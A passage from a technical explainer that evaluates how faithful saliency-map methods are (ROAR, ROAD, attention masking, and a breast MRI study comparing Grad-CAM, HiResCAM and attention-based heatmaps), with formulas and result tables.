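ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the original network recognises trains by the locomotive and ignores the rails. A faithful map marks the locomotive, but when it is removed, the new network can learn to use the rails, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide the effect until all of it is removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. Even so, ROAR mainly measures how much information about the label the marked pixels contain, which may differ from how much the original network used them.

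### Filling the gaps less visibly

The shape of the blanks can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing it leaves a blank on the same side. The retrained network can classify the image from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

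They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ of removed pixels and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every blank has the same colour, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask.

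The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values from the photographs. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the filled pixels harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with each direct neighbour weighted 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the averages.

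Rong and colleagues checked whether this made the test more consistent by ranking eight methods in two ways, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. With the new filling, it was 0.61 after retraining and 0.58 without it. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, so ROAD skips the retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

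Some disagreement between the two orders remained. The eight methods were also all variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which mark scattered pixels. Class activation maps mark large connected patches, and filling these by averaging neighbouring pixels probably leaves a smooth area that a network can still recognise as unusual.

Another bias favours class activation maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. The changes could not add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks and find the same pattern in ROAD. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid produces a blurry map, so a good ROAR or ROAD score for Grad-CAM may partly come from the interpolation.

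### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

A transformer can leave a patch out without replacing it with anything. If $s_{ij}$ is the score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for a removed patch and 1 otherwise, the attention weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Attention masking gives the removed patch a weight of zero, and the other patches share the total. It needs no retraining and no replacement colour, but it works only for networks that exchange information through attention, and it removes whole patches. The network may also not have been trained with missing patches, so the altered input can still be unfamiliar.

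*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, compared attention masking with three replacement colours. It used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and kept each patient's scans in the same group. A pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, processed each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combined the slices into a prediction. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly. It was best at recognising malignant lesions, with an AUROC of 0.81.

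The study tested seven heatmap methods. Two of them, last-layer attention and attention rollout, produce the same map for every class. Three others, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR, combine attention with gradients. The last two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%. They either replaced the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the scans, replaced them with the lowest value in the same scan, or left them out using attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas for the class-specific methods, where lower is better.

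| Method | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, compared with 0.355 for random order, so the test showed little difference between the methods or between them and random order. The black patches may have made the model give nearly the same output for every scan. Its average confidence over the three classes would then be one third, which is close to all of these scores.

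With attention masking, random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336. The study's figures show the methods performing much like random masking only when the replacement value was black, although the study reports this result for fixed values in general. Filling the removed parts with the lowest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking did. Parts of an MRI scan are naturally dark, so this value is probably a less unusual input for the model.

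The choice of replacement also changed which method ranked first. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly ahead when the replacement was black, Grad-CAM was ahead with white and with the lowest value, and the two tied with attention masking. On insertion with attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, gradient attention rollout 0.621, HiResCAM 0.583 and random order 0.505. GMAR's rank is uncertain because another table in the study gives its two versions deletion areas of 0.445 and 0.447 with attention masking, instead of 0.412.

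Class-specific methods have an advantage in this test because their maps are computed for the class whose confidence the test tracks. To remove this advantage, the researchers averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from targeting the tracked class. But absolute gradients also mix evidence for and against a class, so the averaged version poorly represents how Grad-CAM weights features.

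HiResCAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM here, although it is the one with a proof that gradient times value equals a feature's contribution to the logit. The proof requires a single linear layer between the chosen features and the logit. In this model, information from the patches passes through attention, which is nonlinear because of the softmax, and then through a second transformer that combines the slices, so the equality need not hold.

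The result therefore doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows that HiResCAM isn't necessarily more faithful than Grad-CAM in networks the proof doesn't cover. Averaging may have helped Grad-CAM by smoothing out noisy gradients. The ranking comes from one modestly accurate model tested on 116 scans, and it could differ for a stronger classifier.

### Removing the negative regions

Deletion and insertion are poor tests of the negative part of a signed map. Deletion usually removes negative regions last, when the image is almost blank and the score has little room to change. A direct test removes them first, and the score should rise if they count against the class.

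In the four-cell network, the dog map is 4, −1, −2, 0 and each cell contributes a quarter of its value to the logit. Setting the features of one cell after another to zero gives these logits:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative first | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Most positive first | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first curve rises as the negative cells are removed, stays level for the neutral cell and falls for the positive one. A clipped map gives cells 2, 3 and 4 the same value, so it cannot be used to predict this pattern.

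With real pixels, the tester also needs controls. Damage to a picture often makes the probabilities more even, which raises the probability of an unlikely class whatever the tester removes. The rise should therefore be larger than the rise from removing regions of the same size and shape that the map marks as neutral. Tracking a probability or a difference between two logits is safer than tracking a single logit, which can rise along with all the others. The tester must also choose the regions before looking at the scores, because a search can easily find regions that produce a rise. Opti-CAM, which searches for a mask that raises the class's score, raised the class's probability in 93% of photographs.

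Several studies have run tests close to this one. Rong and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, but they looked for a slow drop in accuracy, which doesn't distinguish harmful regions from neutral ones. BiCAM's advantage on ImageNet also came from removing the least relevant patches first, but that score covers neutral and positive patches as well as negative ones. Wang and Wang did isolate the negative regions in a test on similar birds, but they kept those regions and blurred the rest. The negative regions from contrastive maps had the predicted effect, while those from ordinary Grad-CAM had the opposite effect.
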